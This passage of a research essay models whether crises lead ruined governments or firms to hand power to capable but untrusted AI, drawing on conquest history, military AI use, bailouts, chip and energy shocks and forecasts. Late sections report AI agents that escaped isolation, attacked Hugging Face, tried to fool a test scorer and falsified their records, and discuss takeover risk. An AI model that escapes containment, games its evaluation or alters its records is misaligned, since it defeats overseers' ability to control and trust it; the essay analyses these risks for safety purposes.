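#### Objections to the comparison

Cortés may have had much less control than the comparison suggests. Navarrete (2021), in *Cómo funcionaba la coalición interétnica que conquistó México-Tenochtitlan*, argues that he couldn't have commanded his allies, because they had far more soldiers, fed his men and supplied almost everything he knew about the region. After the defeat he wanted to attack Tenochtitlan directly, but his allies pushed him into long campaigns against its tributaries. Those campaigns strengthened the allies and destroyed the tribute network he had hoped to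 take over.

*Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight recent books and says it is misleading to ask how a few Spaniards defeated huge empires. The books describe complex alliances in which many groups pursued their own interests. These accounts undermine Kokotajlo's suggestion that the conquistadors won largely through superior cunning.

But it makes the alliances more relevant to enlistment. Cortés's partners had good reasons to think they could manage him, and during the war they largely did. Navarrete thinks they probably expected a traditional ending, in which the Mexica would surrender and accept a new arrangement, but the war got out of everyone's control. According to Kokotajlo, the Spaniards later broke their treaties and took over the region. Controlling the war's strategy did not give the allies control over what followed. Some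 still did fairly well. Tlaxcala, for example, received privileges through royal decrees.

Kokotajlo's critics objected that disease accounted for much of the conquistadors' success. He first limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew that caveat after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion hadn't changed. He points out that the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque took ports around the Indian Ocean without help from plague. Even if the caveat stood, it would hardly weaken the comparison for ruined actors, because a cluster of crises is a time of chaos.

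Unlike Cortés, an AI would need no food or interpreter and could negotiate with every government at once, which could make it more dangerous. But a government that owned the data centre could switch it off, at least at first. Kokotajlo says that he isn't a historian and that his cases prove nothing about AI.

### Military AI under wartime pressure

In recent wars, armies have trusted AI with tasks that people used to do. Jamming in Ukraine often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so developers wrote software that lets the drone steer itself towards a target after the pilot has chosen it. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to about 70–80%. She also reported that Ukraine had bought about 10,000 drones with AI in 2024, a small fraction of the nearly two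 million drones it made that year.

Russia has moved in the same direction. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. The claim comes from Russia's enemy, but it is consistent with the jamming that both sides faced. Russia also began using drones controlled through long fibre-optic cables, which can't be jammed and require no trust in AI, and Ukraine copied them. Jamming therefore explains part of both sides' move toward autonomous drones, and safer options can also spread by copying, as the fibre-optic drones did.

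Israel widened its use of AI after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The magazine +972 reported in April 2024, citing six intelligence officers, that the army used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. The officers said the army adopted Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after a sample check suggested that the system was correct about 90% of the time. Some said they spent only about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts checked targets independently.

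The United States loosened its standards without being close to defeat. In January 2026, the Pentagon said in its new AI strategy that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't fully share its users' aims. In February, Anthropic refused to let its Claude models be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and within about a day OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. According to The Wall Street Journal, American commanders still used Claude to assess intelligence and help identify targets in the strikes on Iran that began on 28 February.

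Other armies have followed to some extent. In March 2025, NATO bought a version of Maven, an American system that combines intelligence and helps staff choose targets. The purchase took about six months, which is very fast for NATO. Palantir, which makes Maven, also supplies Ukraine and Israel, so adoption may spread through a shared supplier as well as through fear or imitation. But the United States started Project Maven in 2017, and China was planning for AI in warfare before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Many armies would probably have adopted these tools anyway.

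None of these cases is enlistment in the sense used here. Most of these systems are narrow and work under human command. Claude is more general, but commanders used it to support their decisions and did not give it command of forces. The cases show that armies lower their standards of trust under pressure, and sometimes without much pressure, but not that a government would give an AI with unknown aims its own resources and authority.

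### Several enlistments at once

Copying can't cause the first enlistment, but it can strongly affect how many follow. The size of the effect depends on how many other actors are ruined at the time. Suppose one of the 20 actors in the earlier example enlists an untrusted AI early in the year, and the others see what happens before they decide. On average, 0.4 of the other 19 are ruined in a calm year and about six in a shock year.

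| How the others respond | Their enlistment rate | Chance of another enlistment in a calm year | Chance of another enlistment in a shock year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first enlistment puts them off | 5% | 2% | 26% |
| It makes no difference | 10% | 4% | 46% |
| They copy it | 30% | 11% | 85% |

The three enlistment rates are invented. With copying, the expected number of further enlistments is about 1.8 in a shock year and 0.1 in a calm one. Clustering makes copying much more dangerous because it means there are other ruined actors who might copy the first.

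The lowest rate is plausible only if the first enlistment fails before the others decide. The British could see what had gone wrong at Loos within days. Cortés's partners had no such warning, because the Spaniards broke their treaties after the war. An untrusted AI might likewise keep its side of the bargain while it needed human help. Its first partner would then look successful while other ruined governments decided whether to follow.

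## How a global shock can prevent reckless enlistment

A global shock can make enlistment less likely if it cuts off the supply of AI, leads governments to rescue the actors it ruins, or puts AI under stricter control. These effects would probably be strongest if the shock came before AI was worth enlisting and left the main governments secure. A shock that ruined those governments could instead give desperate actors access to capable AI.

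A chip shortage can delay the exposure window, a rescue lowers the ruin rate, and stricter control lowers the enlistment rate. People near ruin often become more cautious, but these mechanisms could stop even a leader who wanted to gamble.

### A war over Taiwan

Nearly all of the most advanced chips come from Taiwan. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of an interview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent puts the island's share of high-end chips at 97%. World Journal's *美AI命脈緊繫台灣 美前眾議員籲「加快軍售」* ("America's AI lifeline is tied to Taiwan") cites a 90% share for one Taiwanese company, TSMC. The figures may differ because "high-end" has no fixed meaning.

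New factories in America have not yet ended this dependence. TSMC makes Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona but has to send them to Taiwan for packaging, which turns a bare chip into a working component. TSMC expects to open an American plant for this step in 2029. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 partners in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*.

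World Journal summarises a scenario by Mike Gallagher, a former congressman, in which China blockades Taiwan in 2027 and then invades. By 2028, work on the most advanced AI has stopped and nobody is building data centres. Gallagher runs Palantir's defence business and uses the scenario to argue for faster arms sales to Taiwan, so it is better read as a warning than as a forecast.

A blockade would hinder companies training new models far more than anyone running existing ones. Suppose the world has ten million AI chips and would normally double that number every year. If deliveries stop and 10% of the chips fail each year, 8.1 million are left after two years, instead of the 40 million companies had planned for. Training a model that needs four times as much computing as its predecessor would then take about five times as long, if developers used the same share of the world's chips. But a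 government that needs 10,000 chips to run an existing model could still find them, because the world would have 810 times that many.

These numbers are invented, and ordinary customers would notice the shortage sooner. In The Western Journal's *A China-Taiwan War Could Bring The Global Economy to Its Knees*, the political scientist Victor Shih expects AI companies to be less able to serve customers. A government at war could outbid those customers or take the machines.

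The effect of a blockade therefore depends heavily on when the war starts. If no existing AI could save a government, a blockade might delay the exposure window by years and give researchers more time to learn how to check AI systems' goals. If such an AI already existed, the blockade would do little to prevent enlistment. Developers could also keep improving their models by using better methods on the chips they had.

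The war would also ruin some actors, starting with Taiwan's government. The Western Journal cites an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that chip shortages under a blockade could cost other industries up to $1.6 trillion a year in revenue. Carmakers and electronics companies would be among the first to suffer.

The shortage might also hurt some rivals more than others. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Chinese regulators are considering a ban on the use of foreign chip factories by companies such as Huawei and Alibaba. If China learned to do without Taiwan's chip factories, a war would slow American developers more than Chinese ones. American leaders who saw their lead disappearing might then give their existing AI more authority.

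In the 20-actor example, suppose AI worth enlisting exists, but each shock has an even chance of cutting every actor off from it. The chance of at least one enlistment in an average year then falls from 8.3% to 5.9%. Even if the enlistment rate doubles in shock years among actors who still have access, the chance falls to 7.2%. A blockade of Taiwan would probably be much less likely than that to cut everyone off, because existing machines would keep running.

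### A long energy shortage

An energy shortage could stop existing models as well as new ones, because data centres can't run without electricity. A government can order a data centre to shut down within hours, while a chip shortage takes much longer to have an effect.

If electricity were merely scarce, research would probably suffer first. Anthropic spent about 71% of its computing budget on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, and the rest on serving customers. If its electricity use splits the same way, it could lose 40% of its power and still serve every customer by cutting its other uses by a little more than half.

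A government that rations electricity decides who gets it, so it could close commercial data centres and keep the one that runs its own AI. Shortages also tend to be worse in countries that import fuel, and AI services cross borders easily. Bessent pointed out in the CBS interview that companies around the world use American data centres. A government with power cuts at home could rent computing from a country with plenty of gas, if that country allowed it.

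A long energy shortage would therefore probably delay better AI, but would only occasionally prevent a determined government from using existing AI.

### Rescue when many fail together

A company may have a better chance of rescue if others fail at the same time. *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) explains why this can happen with banks. Surviving banks can buy a few failed ones, so the regulator doesn't need to spend public money. But when many fail, there are too few healthy buyers, and the regulator does better by saving some or all of the failed banks.

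The pattern has exceptions. In March 2008, American authorities helped rescue a single investment bank, Bear Stearns. In September they let Lehman Brothers fail, although other banks were also in trouble. Within weeks, Congress approved $700 billion to support the financial system.

Suppose two companies each have a 10% chance of failing in a given year. The government never rescues a company that fails alone, but if both fail, there is a 60% chance it rescues them both. If their failures are independent, each company has a 9.4% chance of ruin, meaning failure without a rescue. If they always fail together, that chance drops to 4%. Correlated failures can therefore lower the chance of ruin without changing the chance of failure.

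The drawback is that companies have a reason to fail together. Acharya and Yorulmazer show that banks may choose similar investments because a bank that fails alone gets no help. Small banks have the stronger incentive, since a government might save a very large bank even if it failed alone. Small AI developers could reason the same way and all depend on the same cloud company or source of funding.

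Expecting a rescue could also make companies take larger risks. If the two companies in the example took risks that raised their joint chance of failure to 25%, each would have a 10% chance of failing without a rescue, which is slightly higher than when they failed independently.

Governments would like to promise never to rescue anyone, but companies have good reason to doubt such promises. Chari and Kehoe (2013), in *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation*, find that a well-meaning government does best not to interfere with private contracts if it can commit to that policy. But once companies are failing, the government will be tempted to step in.

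*Too Many to Fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer 2004), an earlier version of the banking paper, suggests two ways to discourage banks from failing together. The regulator can let healthy banks buy failed ones cheaply, which rewards a bank for surviving when others fail, or it can take partial ownership of the banks it rescues.

Public ownership makes a rescue less attractive, but it could leave a company's leaders just as desperate. The American government forced out the chief executive of General Motors when it rescued the company in 2009. An executive who expects the same treatment is still a ruined actor, even if his company is sure to survive. He may prefer gambling on an untrusted AI to losing his job in a rescue. To prevent enlistment, a government would have to promise help early and take control before he could act.

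Rescue also works less well for governments and armies than for companies, because a state can't create soldiers for an ally the way it can create money to save its banks.

### Would governments rescue AI developers?

American politicians and executives have mostly spoken against bailouts. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of government rescue funds in late 2025 and quickly withdrew it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time that the market should deal with the company if its bets went wrong. But OpenAI had asked the White House for grants, loans or loan guarantees to expand industrial capacity.

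In October 2026, two leading House Democrats, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, drafted a resolution against new public money for companies or lenders brought close to failure by an AI crash (Common Dreams, *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*). In November, Senator Bernie Sanders said taxpayers would not bail out the industry, "Not tomorrow. Not next year. Not ever." Democrats will hold a majority in Congress from January 2027, so a rescue that needs new legislation may be hard to pass.

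The Trump administration's behaviour suggests it would be tempted to bail out an AI developer. Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) reports that Nvidia gained $952 billion in market value in one day after President Trump pressed its board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. An Axios reporter called this "a de facto bailout of the AI industry". Trump's intervention gave Nvidia no public money, so it is weak evidence that the government would pay a developer's bills. Gettys, in *Inflation surge leaves Trump's market rescue plan with nowhere to turn*, cites a Wall Street Journal analysis that the rally lasted only one day. Inflation of 3.8% also made it hard for the Federal Reserve to help by cutting interest rates.

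A government that owned part of a developer would have another reason to save it. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* describes talks in mid-2026 about giving the federal government 5% of the company. The government already owned nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel.

Help can also be less visible. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer's *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* calls measures such as looser regulation and protection from lawsuits a "covert bailout". It reports that on 12 November the White House urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. Two months earlier, Bessent had told Congress that liability was the best guarantee of safety, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*.

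Protection from lawsuits could save a developer from bankruptcy and still raise the danger from untrusted AI. If the developer doesn't have to pay when the AI harms outsiders, giving the AI more power costs the developer less.

A federal rescue seems plausible if several developers and their lenders fail together and threaten the wider economy, but unlikely for a single developer whose customers have left for a rival. Developers outside the United States may have less chance of rescue in either case, because few other governments could afford it.

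### When a government takes control

A war or severe crisis may lead a government to direct private AI companies or take them over. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put government orders first. Horowitz's *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* cites a Washington Post report that Pentagon officials discussed using the law to pressure Nvidia's board.

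State control could prevent enlistment by taking the decision away from a developer that was running out of money, or by denying AI to ruined governments abroad. In November 2026, Trump threatened "tremendous penalties" for American companies that build data centres in other countries (Los Angeles Times, *Trump says he’ll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers*, 2026). He wanted to keep the data centres out of China's hands, but the policy would also make it easier for Washington to cut off a foreign government that used American AI recklessly.

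Such a government might turn to China instead. Chinese developers publish some capable models as open weights, files that anyone can download and run. Neither the United States nor China can cut off a government that has already downloaded a model and has its own chips.

A more serious problem is that a state taking over a laboratory may itself be ruined. Suppose a state takes over the five developers from the earlier example, which together had a 4.9% chance a year of at least one enlistment. Suppose also that the state never enlists an untrusted AI when secure but does so half the time when ruined. The takeover then reduces the danger only if the state's own chance of ruin is below about 10% a year.

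With the ruin rates from the 20-actor example, the chance of enlistment after a takeover is 1% in a calm year and 16% in a shock year. Unfortunately, governments are most likely to take over private companies during a shock.

Emergency powers could add to the danger by reducing the number of approvals an enlistment needs. If a government needs approval from its cabinet, its parliament and a private developer, and each independently agrees half the time, all three agree 12.5% of the time. If the government owns the developer and rules by decree, it needs only the cabinet's approval, which it gets 50% of the time. Hindenburg was already ruling by decree when he made Hitler chancellor, so a few advisers were enough to arrange the appointment.

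Some checks on government survive a war. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no authority to seize them, and he gave them back. But a government could give an AI access to military networks within two months, and a court order might not undo that.

### Rules that follow a crisis

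Crises can also lead to lasting rules. Before 2008, international standards required banks to hold common equity, their safest form of capital, equal to 2% of their risk-adjusted assets. The Basel III standards of 2010 raised this to 7%, including a buffer, but the new level took full effect only in 2019, more than a decade after the crisis. Similar rules for AI could reduce enlistment in later crises, but would probably come too late for the one that prompted them.

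The American response to the AI incidents of 2026 was much weaker. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face and probed government websites, the administration signed a 308-word voluntary agreement with leading AI companies. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). The Treasury also set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. Gold Eagle may make it harder for an AI to break into a bank, but it doesn't stop a ruined leader from giving an AI access.

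The incidents killed nobody, so they may be weak evidence of how governments would respond to a real disaster. Bank rules followed the worst financial crisis in decades, whereas AI companies were still driving economic growth when their agents misbehaved.

An agreement between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, is closer to what would be needed. Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos* reports that Bessent said both leaders want humans to take part in major military decisions that involve AI. Neither side has published details. A commander could comply by approving whatever the AI recommended, and a government that expected to lose a war might ignore the agreement.

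### Which shocks suppress enlistment

A shock is more likely to suppress enlistment if it slows AI development before the exposure window opens, or if secure governments remain to rescue and supervise the actors it ruins. It is more likely to encourage enlistment if it ruins governments while capable AI keeps running.

| Shock | Effect on the supply of AI | Who could rescue or restrain ruined actors | Likely effect on enlistment |
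|---|---|---|---|
| War over Taiwan before AI is worth enlisting | Better models arrive years later | Few, because many states are in danger | Suppresses |
| War over Taiwan once such AI exists | Existing models keep running | Few | Encourages |
| Long energy shortage | Research slows and some data centres close | Governments with enough fuel | Suppresses slightly, unless it ruins major governments |
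| Financial crash that mainly hits companies | Research budgets shrink | Governments that can still borrow | Suppresses, if help comes early |
| Debt crisis that hits many governments | Most data centres keep running | The IMF and a few rich states | Encourages |
| AI accident that ruins no government | Binding rules may limit access | Governments, through new laws | Suppresses, if the rules are binding |

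Debt crises are the hardest to classify with confidence, because most governments that run out of money ask for a loan, as Sri Lanka, Zambia and Ghana did. If the IMF could lend to every government that asked, the enlistment rate might stay low. Loans would help less in a war over Taiwan, because no lender can offer a losing army an alternative to surrender.

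## Forecasts: will a wave of crises coincide with capable but untrusted AI?

A wave of crises matters far more if it falls inside the exposure window, when AI is worth enlisting and nobody has yet shown it to be trustworthy. In the 20-actor example, the chance of at least one enlistment during a three-year window is 11% with no shock years and about 54% with one or more.

Forecasters have published odds for advanced AI and for war, but most have forecast only one of the two, so their odds are of little use for estimating whether both will arrive together.

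### When the window opens

The period when AI is capable but untrusted starts at different times for different actors, because they need different things from an AI. An actor that needs help breaking into an enemy's computers may find an AI worth enlisting years before one that needs help running a war economy.

AI may already be capable of carrying out computer attacks while still being untrusted. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws, and it had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, although they recognised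 that it was outside their assigned tasks. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

A losing army would value a system that can coordinate hundreds of hackers for days, but the same event gives the army's experts a reason not to trust it. However, breaking into a company is very different from winning a war, and OpenAI was running a test, not trying to escape ruin.

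Other agents have exceeded their authority. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, the research organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, had documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their tests. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the July attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last.

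### Timeline forecasts

For broader abilities, we have only forecasts, which differ by decades. The AI Futures Project forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, defined as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median as mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's as mid-2030. Three months earlier, their medians were late 2029 and early 2032.

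The group's August update made these dates slightly earlier and added a simple way to estimate them. It starts from *uplift*, which measures how much faster engineers write software with AI. If today's uplift is *u*, an automated coder needs an uplift of *U*, and *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, then the wait in months is

*d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates are *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5. The wait is then 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

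Today's uplift is not known precisely. The AI Futures Project cites a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low, and a survey of Anthropic employees that averaged 4. With the other two estimates unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and an uplift of 4 moves it to September 2027, so the method is fairly stable. In the project's earlier model, one uncertain parameter could move the date from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

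All of the group's August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible. Brendan Halstead, another of its forecasters, gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. He set both figures lower than the model's because the model looked too confident.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters"). Its panel gives much later dates, but for a much harder milestone. The panel defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

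In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

A ruined government could want an AI long before the system met this definition. It wouldn't care whether the system was on sale or could outperform most accountants, and it might pay 50 times the cost of human labour. The panel's dates are therefore better read as an upper bound on when the window opens than as an estimate. The arrival of an automated coder may be too early a marker, because a government at war needs more than software.

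#### How well these forecasters have done

Recent forecasts have missed in both directions. In spring 2026 the institute's panel forecast the longest software task an AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra writes that a similar forecast she made in January already looked too cautious by early March.

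The AI Futures Project estimates that AI has progressed at about 70% to 90% of the pace described in *AI 2027*, its best-known scenario. The scenario had China's government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of expert forecast and finds none of them especially reliable. It concludes that they neither establish nor rule out AGI before 2030.

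### Open-weight models and the number of actors with access

In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. A foreign government that loses access this way can still use an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

Such a model would be only slightly out of date. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The lag may be longer for the abilities that matter most here. Epoch's October estimate for cyber capabilities was six to seven months (*Open-weight models*). The forum post *How far behind are open models?* argues that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two.

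Even an eight-month lag between the best closed models and open ones gives little protection. Suppose only five of the 20 actors can use the best closed models, and the other 15 have to wait for an open model to catch up. With independent crises, a ruin rate of 5% and an enlistment rate of 10%, the chance of at least one enlistment in a three-year window is 24% if the lag is four months and 22% if it is eight. If no open model ever caught up, the chance would be 7%.

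Open models' lag behind closed ones matters more in a war against a rival that has the best closed model. An open model might be too weak to save the losing side, although that side's leaders could still try using it. Running the model also takes hardware, but Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best AI from no more than a year earlier.

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU will restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction would keep some actors from getting the model, but it wouldn't bind a developer in China.

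### What would close the window

None of the forecasts described here gives a date for the end of the period when AI is capable but untrusted. Forecasters can extend a trend in uplift or revenue, but they have no agreed measure of progress in checking an AI's aims, and the date may depend on a discovery that nobody has made.

Evaluators judge agents partly by reading records of what they did, but a clean record is weaker evidence of obedience if the agent could have altered it. In the July attack, many of the agents were looking for ways to falsify their records, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the records they evaluated. The investigators also had far more material than people could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

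METR wants outside experts to investigate the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models and analyse their training data. Such investigations could show why a system misbehaved, but finding the cause of one failure is much easier than showing that a system has no hidden aims.

If it took 18 months to establish that a model is trustworthy, and a clearly better model appeared every six months, the best available model would always be untrusted. A government that expects to fall within weeks may want to use that model anyway, while a secure government could use an older, verified one.

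The period when AI is capable but untrusted might end for some actors before others. A developer could have good evidence that its model is safe but be unable to convince a foreign government that suspects the model has a hidden loyalty. If a verified model were available only from a hostile country, a ruined government might still turn to an unverified one.

### Forecasts of war and financial crisis

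The most specific war forecasts are about Taiwan. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post written between mid-2025 and mid-2026, cites odds from the prediction market Manifold of about 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. These odds probably exclude blockades. They imply a chance of about 19% over 2028 and 2029, or about 10% a year, if no invasion happens by the end of 2027.

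In late April, traders on another market, Polymarket, put the chance of an invasion by 30 June 2026 at 2%. Over nine weeks, that is equivalent to about 11% a year if the danger is constant. Both figures may be too high, since a trader who is sure that nothing will happen earns little by betting on it. The invasion didn't happen, but this is almost no evidence about which forecaster was right, because that outcome was very likely under either a 2% or a 0.2% forecast.

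Specialists sounded calmer in the views collected by Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?* (2026). The Economist Intelligence Unit considered a deliberate invasion unlikely, mostly because the United States might intervene. The analyst Amanda Hsiao argued in March that China's leadership had in effect ruled out an invasion for at least two years by purging its top commanders. If she is right, that period could end in spring 2028, just before Kokotajlo's estimated dates for an automated coder. Such judgments deserve some caution, though, because the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored experts' political forecasts over two decades and found that most did poorly.

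For *Global Foresight 2036*, the Atlantic Council surveyed nearly 450 experts in late 2025 about the next ten years. The future it describes based on their answers includes a conflict over Taiwan that threatens to become a world war, and AI that matches or surpasses human abilities. A ten-year horizon suits the question better than a market that closes in a few months, but no one will be able to score the answers for a long time.

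Economic forecasts usually have short horizons. The IMF's growth forecast for 2026 implies no worldwide recession that year, but it does not cover 2028. A 2026 report from Tsinghua University's CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, treats a partial collapse of the AI bubble and a crisis in US government debt as unlikely but serious, and warns that several risks could converge. Stimson Center's *Top Ten Global Risks* adds that weaker international institutions and rivalry between great powers leave states less able to cooperate in the next financial crisis. Fewer governments would then be rescued, so a crash of the same size could ruin more of them.

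### Forecasts that combine AI and crises

The Forecasting Research Institute came closest to a joint forecast of disasters and AI progress in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), for which it asked a panel about disasters under different rates of progress. By 2030, AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert puts the chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress.

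The panel also forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. Two are now, and the median expert expects about the same number when no particular pace of AI progress is assumed, but gives a roughly 25% chance of four or more if progress is rapid. This suggests that experts expect AI to make politics less stable, although a democracy can become authoritarian without its leaders ever expecting to lose power. The forecasts don't cover how many governments would be ruined, or whether that would happen while AI was still untrusted.

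Earlier forecasting projects also covered both AI and conflict. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2022) used professional forecasters from the website Metaculus to study AI in nuclear command systems, US–China tension, and the use of nuclear weapons. It appeared before ChatGPT, so its forecasts are now badly out of date. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology based its forecasting questions on three scenarios that combined the AI industry with US–China tension, according to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future*.

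The 37% chance of an invasion of Taiwan before 2030 and the 60% chance of an automated coder by then can't simply be multiplied to get the chance of both, because an invasion could delay the coder. The product, 22%, may be too high. Halstead's 60% assumes that nothing slows AI development, but a war over Taiwan would interrupt the supply of chips. If the invasion came first, the automated coder might not arrive until well after 2030.

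Multiplying the two probabilities works better if the invasion comes after the automated coder, because it can then no longer delay the coder. If the two events are otherwise independent and equally likely to come in either order, the chance that both happen in this order is about 11%. It is probably lower, because the forecasts put the automated coder towards the end of the period, which leaves less time for an invasion to follow.

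Wars and AI may also have a common cause. The post on Taiwan points out that most AI forecasts assume a conflict with China would be about AI, and argues that one could easily start for other reasons. If a conflict did start over AI, it would be more likely to come just as AI was becoming powerful, and 11% would be too low.

If the Forecasting Research Institute's median is closer to the date when capable but untrusted AI first appears, today's war forecasts end decades too early to be of much use. We would then have to rely on long-run rates of war and financial crisis.

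### The chance of enlistment over a whole window

Without a joint forecast, the 20-actor example can still show which assumptions matter. Over a three-year exposure window, the chance of at least one enlistment is about 26% if crises are independent, and about 23% if shocks occur in one year in ten and the average ruin rate stays the same.

If AI itself causes enough wars, coups or bankruptcies to make three years in ten shock years, the three-year chance rises to 43%. The whole increase comes from having more crises, which raise the average ruin rate from 5% to 0.3 × 32% + 0.7 × 2% = 11%. If the same number of crises struck independently, the chance would be even higher, at about 48%, so clustering lowers it by about five points.

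| Length of window | Independent crises, ruin rate 5% | Shocks in one year in ten, ruin rate 5% | Shocks in three years in ten, ruin rate 11% | Independent crises, ruin rate 11% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.5% | 8.3% | 17.1% | 19.8% |
| 3 years | 26.0% | 22.9% | 43.0% | 48.5% |
| 5 years | 39.4% | 35.2% | 60.8% | 66.9% |
| 10 years | 63.3% | 58.0% | 84.7% | 89.1% |

The length of the window matters more than clustering does. If shocks occur in one year in ten, extending the window from three years to five adds about 12 points, while clustering never changes the figure by more than about six points in the table. Having a method of checking AI systems' aims two years sooner would therefore help more than knowing exactly how crises are related.

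In the table, a shock year doesn't make another more likely, but wars and debt crises often last for years. Suppose instead that a three-year window has a 10% chance of being all shock years and a 90% chance of being all calm years. The average ruin rate is still 5%, but the chance of at least one enlistment falls to 19%. That figure is a weighted average of 86% in a shock window and 11% in a calm one, so a forecast of which kind of window is coming would be much more informative than the average alone.

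Three shock years in ten is a pessimistic assumption. The median expert on the institute's panel gives a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2035. Together, these imply about a 31% chance by 2035, or roughly 4% a year. Even if every event of that size ruined six governments out of 20, which few would, shock years would rise only from 10% to about 14% of all years, and the three-year chance from 23% to 27%.

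The panel's question covers only single events, so it leaves out slower damage, such as a country losing its export income to foreign AI. It may also exclude wars that start because a state fears its rival's AI, if forecasters didn't count those as harm caused by AI.
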